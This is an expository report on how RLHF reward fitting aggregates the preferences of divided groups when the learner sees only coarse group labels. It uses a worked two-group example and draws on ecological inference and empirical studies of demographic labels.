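# Aggregating the preferences of divided groups when a model sees only group labels

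## Voters, groups and learned preference models

Developers train language models partly on data from people who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce more answers like those. This works well when people broadly agree on what a good answer is, but when they disagree, the training has to combine their preferences somehow. The developers often cannot tell who lost out, because the data include at most one coarse fact about each person, such as an age band or a country.

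*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one, for instance that healing takes time. A developer with one chatbot for everybody must decide which reply it gives, or how often it gives each. Knowing people's countries is of limited help, because people within a country differ. Zhang and colleagues showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and let them choose among answers that expressed different values. In all five countries people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards traditional answers and another substantial share towards secular ones.

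In this report, a voter is a person whose choices train the model, and a group label is the only fact about a voter that the learner can see. A subgroup is a set of voters who share a label and have preferences in common that others with the label do not hold. The learner cannot see which voters belong to a subgroup.

### A population of two groups

The running example uses an invented population in which every voter is labeled A or B. There is one prompt with two answers, x and y.

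| Label | Subgroup | Mass | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.35 | x |
| A | A2 | 0.25 | y |
| B | none | 0.40 | y |

The mass of a group or subgroup is the fraction of the population it makes up, so group A has mass 0.60. A2 and B together make up the 65% of the population that wants y. Inside group A, however, 0.35 out of 0.60, or 58.3%, want x (own calculation). This 58.3% is a group average, the fraction of a labelled group that prefers one answer to another. The larger group leans towards x while the population as a whole leans towards y because everyone in B wants y and A is split. The two groups differ in cohesion, the degree to which a group's members agree.

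The example assumes that each group's share of the training comparisons (its comparison share) equals its mass, which real data collection rarely achieves. It also assumes that every voter has a settled preference and always reports it. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), only some responses in real data come from stable preferences. Others come from weak preferences that the wording of the task helps create, or from people who had no preference at all.

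Finally, a person's utility is 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. This makes everyone's stake equal, so an answer's average utility is the fraction of people who prefer it. It also leaves out how much each person cares, which choices between two answers don't show. If the members of A1 cared more than 1.86 times as much as everyone else, x would have the higher average utility, but the votes would be the same (own calculation).

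Group A is less artificial than it may seem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers, and measured agreement on toxicity within six groups (women, men, liberals, conservatives, White and Black raters). Agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from careless rating rather than differing opinions, and rating toxicity isn't quite the same task as choosing an answer, but none of the six groups resembles B.

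### From choices to scores

A training record usually holds a prompt, the answer that the voter chose and the answer that the voter rejected. The developers want to get from a pile of such records to a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The standard bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

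P(y chosen over x) = σ(r(y) − r(x)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here r(y) is the score of y. If two responses have equal scores, y wins half the time. If its score is higher by 1, y wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between two scores matters.

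To find the scores, the training procedure minimises a log loss. Each comparison contributes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores far higher, and grows roughly in line with the gap when the model has the order wrong. In the running example the only thing to fit is the gap d = r(y) − r(x). Each vote for y pushes d up with a force of 1 − σ(d), and each vote for x pushes it down with a force of σ(d). The two sides balance when

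0.65 × (1 − σ(d)) = 0.35 × σ(d),

that is, when σ(d) = 0.65. The gap is then log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The average loss at that point is 0.647, against 0.693 for a gap of zero. A gap of 3 would do much worse, at 1.099, because the model would be confidently wrong about everyone in A1 (own calculation).

The fitted model correctly predicts that a random voter picks y 65% of the time. But it would have fitted the same gap to a population of identical people who each waver, picking y on 65% of occasions. The gap would describe each of those people, but it describes no voter in the running example, where each voter picks the same answer every time. The formula is usually read as describing people who waver. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes the same preference mechanism for all annotators. Under that assumption,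 A1's votes are errors, and more data would help to average them out.

In practice, developers fit one function that scores all answers to all prompts, including answers no voter compared, instead of fitting a separate score for each answer. They typically start with a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes such models with 350 million to about 70 billion parameters.

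### From scores to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into three phases. Developers fine-tune the language model on good examples, fit the reward model, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models are still central to such pipelines, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), although the choices they learn from may now come from AI systems as well as from people.

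The last phase includes a brake. Pure pursuit of reward could drag the language model far from sensible text, so developers maximise

average reward − (1/k) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number k sets how strongly training favors answers with high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for the ideal case in which training can reach any distribution over answers. The new probability of an answer is then proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × reward).

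A lottery is a fixed probability distribution over answers, and the formula shows how a vote produces one. Suppose the starting model gives x and y half the time each. With k = 1, the trained model gives y in 65% of replies, which happens to match the vote. With k = 5 it gives y in 95.7% of them, and with k = 10 in 99.8% (own calculation). A1 has 35% of the votes in all three cases. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect, in which aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can become large once a language model is trained against it.

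Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities and applies the same logistic loss to them directly. This simplifies the engineering but does not resolve the disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit difference in reward and offers no theory of whose preferences count.

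### Why the fit is already a vote

Fitting a reward would be ordinary estimation if all voters were imperfect judges of one shared standard. Halpern and colleagues argue that when voters want different things, fitting a reward becomes preference aggregation, the subject of social choice theory, which studies how voting rules turn individual preferences into collective decisions. With enough data, and if the model can give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry fitting produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average share of wins against all the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the general point that loss functions act as aggregation rules even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

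*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists where the analogy fails. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible answers are unlimited, each voter sees only a few of them, and the voters may not represent the public. RLHF also needs a function that can score answers nobody has seen, rather than a single winner. Dai and Fleisig therefore split the task into two problems, generalising from the available comparisons and combining the preferences of people who disagree. They wrote that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. The running example deliberately avoids that problem by having only two answers, which everyone has compared, but people still disagree about them.

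*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that no aggregation of differing preferences is value-neutral. It cites Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. The conclusion hardly depends on the theorem, because any single lottery over x and y fixes how often A1 gets what it prefers and how often everyone else does. Choosing a fifty-fifty lottery is as much a decision as choosing any other. This doesn't show that giving y to everyone is wrong. A 65% majority is a respectable reason to do so, provided somebody has actually decided that the majority should win.

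Developers face the same decision when they use written criteria in place of a reward model. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate and write criteria for good answers. For a prompt on whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion asked for arguments on both sides, so that users could reach their own conclusion, and another asked for a clear, one-sided stance. Both had positive average ratings. The researchers also built a shorter list of highly rated criteria that do not conflict with one another, which included the request for both sides but not the request for a stance. They acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among their participants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same project, had already admitted that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

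How much this matters depends on why the voters were consulted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes voters who extend the designers' own judgment, voters who provide evidence about some fact, and voters who have authority because they represent the public, as a "mini-legislature". If a majority and a minority differ sharply, there is little reason to do anything further when the voters only extend the designers' judgment, according to the paper. When they provide evidence or represent the public, it may make sense to weight their choices by group.

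### What the learner knows, and when

Weighting by group requires group labels. Developers may have no labels, labels only during training, or labels both during training and when the model is in use.

Without labels, the learner in the running example sees only that 65% of choices favour y, so all users get the same lottery. This is the standard set-up for RLHF. Some methods try to recover groups from the data, as *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) does when nobody has annotated them.

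When labels exist in training only, the training data also show that A leans towards x by 58.3% to 41.7% and that B is unanimous for y. Users later arrive without labels, so they must all still share one lottery, but the training labels can change which one. A developer might give one group's comparisons more weight, or fit one reward per group and train a single model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute a method of the second kind to earlier work by Chakraborty and others.

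If the label is also available when the model is used, the developer can give A and B different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study this case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, and they use the word policy only for a rule that assigns a lottery to each user, possibly depending on the user's label. They think the case is realistic because chatbots with user accounts already have access to settings, custom instructions and a memory of past conversations. In their model, the developer names the groups before training, a user may belong to several at once, and the learner need not know any group's mass. The method of Ramesh and colleagues also fits this case. It gives extra weight to the worst-off group during training, but it also puts the group label in the prompt, so the finished model is meant to be used with a label.

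In the running example, such a policy can give A and B different lotteries, but it must give A1 and A2 the same lottery because they carry the same label.

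## What a group label hides about its members

Collecting more data of the same kind would not help the developer to tell A1 from A2. Suppose that each voter makes one comparison, and that the developer records the voter's label along with it. As the number of voters grows, the fraction of A's voters who choose x settles at the group average, which is the mean of the subgroups' choice probabilities weighted by mass:

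P(x over y | A) = (0.35 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂) / 0.60.

Here p₁ is the chance that a member of A1 chooses x, and p₂ is the same chance for a member of A2. In the running example p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the average is 58.3%. The developer can estimate this average as precisely as the budget allows, but can't use the data to determine p₁ and p₂ separately, or how the mass of 0.60 divides between the two subgroups.

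A reward model that takes the label as an input gives the same result. For A, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.583/0.417), or 0.34 in favour of x. For B, no finite gap fits best, because nobody in B chose x and a larger gap in favour of y always fits slightly better (own calculation). The method of Brodkey and colleagues also learns from one comparison per user. It uses a margin, the chance that an answer wins minus the chance that it loses, averaged over all users the learner cannot distinguish. For A, the margin of x over y is 16.7 percentage points, whatever mixture of people produces it.

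### Different groups, identical data

Suppose two groups face the same choice between x and y. In the first, half of the members always want x and the other half always want y. In the second, nobody has a preference, and members choose by tossing a fair coin. A random member votes for x with probability ½ in both groups, since in the first group the probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If voters answer independently, any particular sequence of n votes has probability (½)ⁿ in both groups. Any method that uses only the votes will therefore return each possible result with the same probability for both groups.

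The argument also holds for uneven splits. The probability of a data set is a product with one factor per voter, and each factor depends only on the mass of the voter's group, the chance of showing that pair of answers, and the group average for the pair. Two populations with the same values for these three quantities therefore give every data set the same probability.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much this leaves open. They describe a group's answers to one question with three numbers:

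- μ is the fraction who choose x minus the fraction who choose y.
- τ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance, across people, of each person's own average answer, with x counted as +1 and y as −1.
- α is the fraction of answers with no real preference behind them, which the forced choice turns into coin tosses.

One-off choices reveal μ. The other two can take any non-negative values for which α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². In group A, μ is 0.167, and at least three very different groups fit (own calculation):

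| Possible make-up of A | Chooses x | Firmly wants y | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3% always want x, 41.7% always want y | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Everyone wavers and picks x 58.3% of the time | 58.3% | none | 0 | 0 |
| 16.7% always want x, 83.3% have no preference | 58.3% | none | 0.14 | 0.83 |

The running example assumes the first row, but a developer who had only the data could not know that A2 exists. A better statistical test would not help. Suppose a test returns "firm split" with probability q when a group is firmly split. It returns "firm split" with the same probability when the group merely wavers. The test is therefore wrong with probability 1 − q for the firmly split group and q for the wavering one, and at least one of these error rates must be one half or more.

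B is an exception because its unanimity means τ and α must both be zero, but this assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. If they tended to pick the longer answer, for example, B's unanimity could also hide indifference. Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it is the case most favourable to the learner, and they note that an uneven or unknown tie-break would make the labels even harder to interpret.

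The three rows call for different treatment. In the first, giving x to everyone in A fails 41.7% of the group, and it may be worth finding out who those members are. In the second, a developer can reasonably average out the wavering, and in the third, most people don't mind either way. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question, for which the right response was to average out noise, to personalise or to ask for more information. They gave all three kinds matching one-off choices, and a rule that used only those choices picked the right response about as often as chance. Because the data were synthetic, this illustrates the proof but doesn't show how often real annotators fall into each row.

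Adding more answers does not help either if each voter makes only one comparison. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers in the order x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if the halves ranked them y, x, z and z, x, y. The data are the same in both cases, but everyone's second choice, and so the obvious compromise, is y in the first case and x in the second (own calculation). To learn more, the developer needs a different kind of data, such as repeat responses from the same people or a button for "no preference".

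### How much of the variation lies between groups

A label can still be useful without revealing the subgroups, and one way to measure how useful is to split the variation in choices. Count a vote for y as 1 and a vote for x as 0. The variance over the whole population is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Part of it comes from the distance between each group's average and the population's:

0.60 × (0.4167 − 0.65)² + 0.40 × (1 − 0.65)² = 0.0817.

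The rest comes from variation inside the groups. B contributes nothing because it is unanimous, and A contributes

0.60 × 0.4167 × 0.5833 = 0.1458.

So 36% of the variation lies between the groups and 64% within A (own calculation). Someone who guesses a 65% chance of y for every voter has a mean squared error of 0.2275. Someone who knows the labels, and guesses 41.7% for A and 100% for B, has an error of 0.1458. Someone who could see the subgroups would make no errors. If the task is instead to name each voter's choice, guessing y for everyone is wrong for the 35% of voters in A1, while guessing x for everyone in A and y for everyone in B is wrong for the 25% in A2.

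The within-group part measures variation in choices, which can come from individuals wavering as well as from disagreement between people. If everyone in A wavered, as in the second row of the table, it would still be 0.1458. A large within-group part therefore doesn't prove that a label hides opposed subgroups, but a small one limits how much disagreement the label can hide, and in B it rules out any.

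### When the size of a subgroup is known

Developers sometimes know something about a subgroup from another source. Suppose that x is the reply that draws on religious faith, and that A1 consists of the religious members of A, who make up 58.3% of the group according to a census. The votes show that 58.3% of A wants x. The two figures don't establish that the religious members are the ones who want x, although that is true in the running example.

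Two sociologists, Duncan and Davis, showed in 1953 what such totals do establish, and Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, explain their method of bounds. The group average has to satisfy

0.583 = 0.583 × p₁ + 0.417 × p₂,

where p₁ is now the unknown fraction of religious members who want x, and p₂ the fraction of the other members who do. Neither can be below 0 or above 1. If p₂ is 0, then p₁ must be 1. If p₂ is 1, the other members already supply 41.7 of the 58.3 points, so the religious members supply only 16.7, and p₁ is 0.167/0.583, or 28.6%. Support for x among the religious members can therefore lie anywhere from 28.6% to 100%, and among the others anywhere from 0% to 100% (own calculation). The developer can't even say which of the two likes x more.

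For a subgroup that makes up a fraction s of a group whose average is m, the general bounds are

max(0, (m − (1 − s))/s) ≤ p ≤ min(1, m/s).

In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) give a version for many neighbourhoods at once and show that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more information or assumptions. They add that the interval is often wide.

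The width of the range of possible values for a subgroup depends a good deal on the subgroup's size. Duncan and Davis used figures for Chicago in 1940, when 409,853 women had jobs. Of these women, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. With these totals, anywhere from none to all of the nonwhite women could have been in domestic service. For white women the range is only 1.6% to 8.8%, partly because there were too few nonwhite women to fill all the domestic jobs. In group A, any subgroup with less than 41.7% of the members could want x unanimously or not at all (own calculation). This is awkward because a majority is most likely to outvote small subgroups.

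Cho and Manski emphasise that the problem comes from the type of data, so a larger sample does not solve it. Getting a single figure requires assumptions, which can largely determine the result. In their example, one precinct has 150 Black and 350 White voters and gives the Democrat 300 votes. Another has 350 Black and 430 White voters and gives the Democrat 400. These totals fit two different assumptions. If each racial group supports the Democrat at the same rate in both precincts, then 19% of Black voters and 78% of White voters chose the Democrat. If Black and White voters in the same precinct support the Democrat at the same rate, then both groups gave the Democrat 60% in the first precinct and 51% in the second.

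Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to study Covid-19 vaccination by political party in the United States. They assumed that the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same county runs in the same direction as the difference between members of one party who live in more and less Republican counties. Under this assumption, they estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The interval for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than under the plain method of bounds, and it excluded zero. But to support the assumption, they used individual records of about a million people, which a developer who has only group labels would lack.

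### From groups to individuals

With many labelled groups, a developer could instead look for a pattern across them. If groups with more religious members chose the faith-based reply more often, the developer might infer that religious people prefer it.

In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that correlations across groups can be a poor guide to correlations across individuals. He used literacy data from the 1930 US census for people aged ten and over. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For foreign birth, the correlation with illiteracy was −0.619 across regions but 0.118 across individuals. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against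 3.1% of people born in the country (own calculation from his table). The sign can change in this way when immigrants settle mostly in regions where the native-born are unusually literate.

The mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. Robinson traced the problem to the same gap in the data that Duncan and Davis worked with, which is that regional percentages depend only on each region's totals, and many different arrangements of individuals fit the same totals. He also found that the size of the areas matters, since the correlation between race and illiteracy fell from 0.946 across nine regions to 0.773 across 48 states. By that logic, grouping voters by continent instead of by country would tend to make a pattern look stronger, even though a continent is the vaguer label.

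The running example can produce the same reversal. Suppose that 58.3% of A is religious, as before, and that nobody in B is. Then A, which has all the religious people, leans towards x, and B wants y. In the original example every religious person wants x and nobody else does, so the individual correlation between being religious and wanting x is 1. At the other end of the bounds, the labelled votes are identical, but x is supported by 28.6% of religious people and everyone in A2. Those in A2 make up 38.5% of the non-religious people in the whole population, so the correlation is −0.10 (own calculation).

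If a developer knows only that a user has the label A, the group average of 58.3% is still the right estimate of the chance that the user wants x. But the average does not describe each member or show which members want x.

### When observers picture the wrong mixture

So far the group average itself has been correct. An observer can also get the average wrong by misjudging who is in the group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, model this for people and language models that estimate how a demographic group would judge something, for instance what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. They treat the group as a mixture of latent subcommunities, which nobody observes directly. Subcommunity c makes up a fraction w_c of the group and has an average judgment f_c, so the group average is f = Σ w_c f_c. An observer has a different mixture in mind, with fractions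 q_c, perhaps because the observer's own friends come mostly from one part of the group. The resulting error is

b = Σ (q_c − w_c) f_c.

Suppose an observer believes that A1 makes up 80% of A, when it really makes up 58.3%. The observer would then estimate support for x at 80%, which is 21.7 points too high (own calculation).

Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

b² ≤ V × χ², where V = Σ w_c (f_c − f)² and χ² = Σ (q_c − w_c)² / w_c.

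V measures how much the subcommunities differ in their judgments, and χ² measures how far the observer's mixture is from the real one. In the example, V is 0.243 and χ² is 0.193. Their product is 0.047, the square of 0.217, because the limit is always an equality with two subcommunities (own calculation). There is no error of this kind if the group is cohesive, like B, because V is zero, or if the observer has the proportions right, even if the group is divided. The limit doesn't hold if the observer imagines a subcommunity that doesn't exist, and the paper gives invented stereotypes in language models as an example.

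Even a distorted picture of a group can predict its average better than one member's vote, which can only be for or against. Using one random member of A to estimate the whole group gives a mean squared error of 0.243. The observer who believes the 80% figure has an error of 0.047, and only the average of six or more members' votes does better (own calculation). Amin and colleagues found something similar with real ratings of 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. For women, a single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. But on a second data set, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's error grew as the groups became more specific. Human estimators were also more accurate than most of the models at predicting how the judgments of men and non-binary people differ on each comment.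 All of these are estimates of an average, so even a perfect one would not show how a group is divided.

The same arithmetic applies to recruiting voters. If A1 supplied 80% of A's comparisons, perhaps because its members are easier to reach online, the learner would converge to an estimate of 80% support for x in A. This imbalance would not show up in the labels, because A would still supply 60% of all comparisons, matching its mass. If A1's share of A's comparisons rose above 83.3%, x would win the pooled vote even though 65% of the population wants y (own calculation).

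## How well real group labels predict preferences

The running example was built so that a voter's label is informative. Real labels such as gender, age or country may be more or less informative, and researchers have measured this in ways that are easy to confuse. Some test whether groups differ on average, some whether a person's label helps predict their choices, and some whether a model given a label reproduces the spread of opinion among people with that label.

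A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Here are three ways of guessing the choices of voters in the running example (own calculation):

| Rule | Chance of matching a voter's choice | Gap between A and B in support for y |
|---|---|---|
| y for everyone | 65% | 0 points |
| x for everyone in A, y for everyone in B | 75% | 100 points |
| x for a random 58.3% of A, y for everyone else | 70.8% | 58.3 points |

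Support for y is 41.7% in A and 100% in B, a true gap of 58.3 points. The rule that matches the most voters exaggerates this gap and omits A2's preference for y. Reproducing both the gap and the split inside A means matching fewer voters, because the rule that does so often assigns x to members of A2 and y to members of A1.

### Differences between group averages

Labelled groups often differ on average, but how often depends on the label. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and sorted respondents by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. For each label, they kept only the questions on which at least two groups had different most common answers. Of 1,065 training questions, 939 (88%) qualified for Democrats and Republicans, but only 450 (42%) for men and women.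 These counts don't show how large the differences are, because a few respondents can change which answer is most common.

How well group labels predict preferences also depends on the topic. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) describes mixed results from earlier research on annotators, the people who label texts for training data. LGBTQ annotators, for example, tend to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators do, but a comparison of men and women on four language tasks found no significant differences.

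### Predicting individuals from their labels

Orlikowski and colleagues then tested whether such labels improve predictions about individuals. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 US annotators on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a shared language model with a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own judgments. In a second version, they added a layer for each group, shared by its members, such as one for women and one for men. They did this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation in turn. Extra layers might help just by making the model bigger, so they trained a third version with the same layers and group sizes but assigned annotators to groups at random.

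The model did no better with real groups than with random ones. Its score is macro F1, out of 100, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments. For women, the model scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was statistically significant for any group.

This result is strong but answers a fairly narrow question. The baseline had already learned from about 17 judgments per annotator (own calculation), so the experiment shows that a label adds little to a record of someone's own behaviour. It doesn't show that a label is useless for predicting a stranger. The researchers accept that group attributes can serve as base rates for individuals and warn against reading the result as a refutation. They also tested only one attribute at a time and suggest that such groups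 might be too coarse.

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both points in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five data sets in which 2,614 US annotators had given 147,297 ratings of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of 21,632 texts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with the kind of output layer that reward models use. One version of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or all of these.

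When the model had seen other ratings by the same annotators, the four attributes improved its predictions for new texts on all five tasks. The annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone.

To find out why attributes help with familiar people but not with new ones, the researchers separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those who shared theirs with many others. The gains were largest for the unique annotators and inconsistent for the others. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to learn her individual habits. A developer who tests labels on familiar voters could therefore wrongly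 conclude that the labels predict preferences, when they only identify people.

People who share several labels still often disagree. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) divided respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and examined one question on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. Guessing the most common answer in each person's subgroup would be right 56% of the time on abortion and 59% on immigration, with subgroups weighted by population. Guessing the most common answer in the whole sample would be right about 50% and 55% of the time. Using all four labels therefore improves accuracy by roughly 6 and 4 percentage points (own calculation, approximate because the whole-sample figures are unweighted).

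Even these gains are probably too high. The guesses are tested on the same respondents they come from, and 6,475 respondents in 395 subgroups is an average of only 16 each. A subgroup with one respondent is unanimous by definition. Such small subgroups also affect the figures of 77% for abortion and 74% for immigration, which count every subgroup equally regardless of size. Those figures make people with the same four labels look much more united than the population-weighted figures do. In the weighted data, two random members of a subgroup would agree about 44% of the time on abortion and 45% on immigration.

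### Labels as a way to personalise a chatbot

Ratings and survey answers differ from choices between chatbots. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had taken part in an earlier project, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers. Two years after that project, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which:

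- an unmodified Llama model
- a model fine-tuned on everybody's earlier ratings together
- a model fine-tuned in the same way, but with an added component that represented each person's own ratings
- a model whose prompt contained information about the user.

For the last of these, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of prompt. One gave only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status, and the other added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. The results differed very little.

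Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the prompted ones, so prompting may be a weak way to use any information about a user. The results therefore don't show that demographic facts are as informative as someone's actual preferences. The fine-tuned models also gave longer and more sycophantic answers, which people rewarded in short conversations, though this advantage has little to do with knowing the user.

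Adding the component for individual preferences improved only marginally on training with everyone's ratings pooled. Kirk and colleagues suggest one reason why pooled training can still personalise to some extent. People with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model can learn which kinds of answer suit which kinds of prompt. In the running example everyone sends the same prompt, so a model could not personalise this way.

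Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had more success with demographic labels. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, and had seven language models answer 55 of its questions on each person's behalf. Each model answered once with no information about the person and once with a profile that listed age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. The researchers then correlated the models' answers with the real people's.

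The profile raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.27. The two models that did worst without a profile gained the most. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.34 to 0.61 and QwQ-32B from 0.40 to 0.61, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. For the two smallest models, the profile lowered the correlation slightly.

These correlations are calculated across 55 questions, and some answers are popular with nearly everyone. A model can raise its score by getting better at recognising the popular answers, without getting better at telling people apart. That would explain why the models that scored lowest at first gained the most, although Zhong and colleagues attribute the gains to the models relying on group stereotypes. Either way, a higher correlation is weak evidence that the labels distinguish between individuals.

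### When a label matters for the group but not for the individual

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how real people voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each person's profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Among 5,141 respondents who voted Democratic or Republican in 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Their errors in the overall Democratic share were small, at 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama.

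The errors within groups were much larger. Claude estimated the Democratic share among men 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points too low in the three elections, and the share among women too high each time. Its estimated gap between men and women was about three times the actual gap.

The researchers then left one attribute at a time out of the 2020 profiles. Each row of this table covers the groups defined by the omitted attribute. The group error is the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's predicted and reported Democratic share.

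| Left out | Group error, Claude | Group error, Llama | Change in individual accuracy (Claude, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.3 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 6.9 | −0.5, 0.0 |
| Gender | 7.1 → 5.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 | −0.3, +0.5 |
| Education | 4.8 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 | +0.2, +1.2 |

Leaving out race increased the group error by about 40% for both models but hardly changed individual accuracy. This is possible because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a group's total. If a model gets 20 voters out of 100 wrong, the group's total is right when ten errors favour each party, but off by 20 points when all 20 favour the same party. Individual accuracy is 80% either way (own calculation). Without race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low, so the rest of the profile did not replace the information that race gave about that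 group's average.

Leaving out gender had the opposite effect because the models had given it too much weight. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned all men to one party and all women to the other in all 20 repetitions. With the full profile, Claude still made the gender gap in 2020 3.6 times too large, and leaving out gender reduced this to 1.3 times. Leaving out education also helped Claude but made no significant difference for Llama.

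The researchers tried to reduce the errors by telling Claude not to under-represent anyone's racial group, but its largest group error more than doubled in all three elections, although the increase in 2016 was not statistically significant. In 2020 the largest error was for Native American voters, whose Democratic share Claude overestimated by 12.4 points before the instruction and by 25.8 points after it. There were only 89 such voters, so the exact figures are uncertain. Asking Claude several times and taking the majority answer didn't help either, because it repeated the same prediction for over 99% of voters.

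### Reproducing the spread within a group

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and three Llama models to answer the abortion and immigration questions as members of each of the 395 subgroups. On abortion, GPT-4 gave more than 95% probability to a single answer in 80% of the subgroups, while human respondents were that united in 40%. On immigration, GPT-4 did so in nearly all subgroups, while human respondents were that united in only 30%. The very small subgroups make people look more united than they are, so the true difference is probably larger.

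The table at the start of this section shows a possible reason for this. In group A, always answering x matches 58.3% of members, while choosing x for a random 58.3% of them matches only 51.4% (own calculation). Li and colleagues prove that, in general, always giving the most common answer maximises the expected number of matches. They propose that training for accuracy leads language models towards this strategy. Their smallest model was less accurate and less uniform, which fits this idea, but they did not test it by training models under different objectives.

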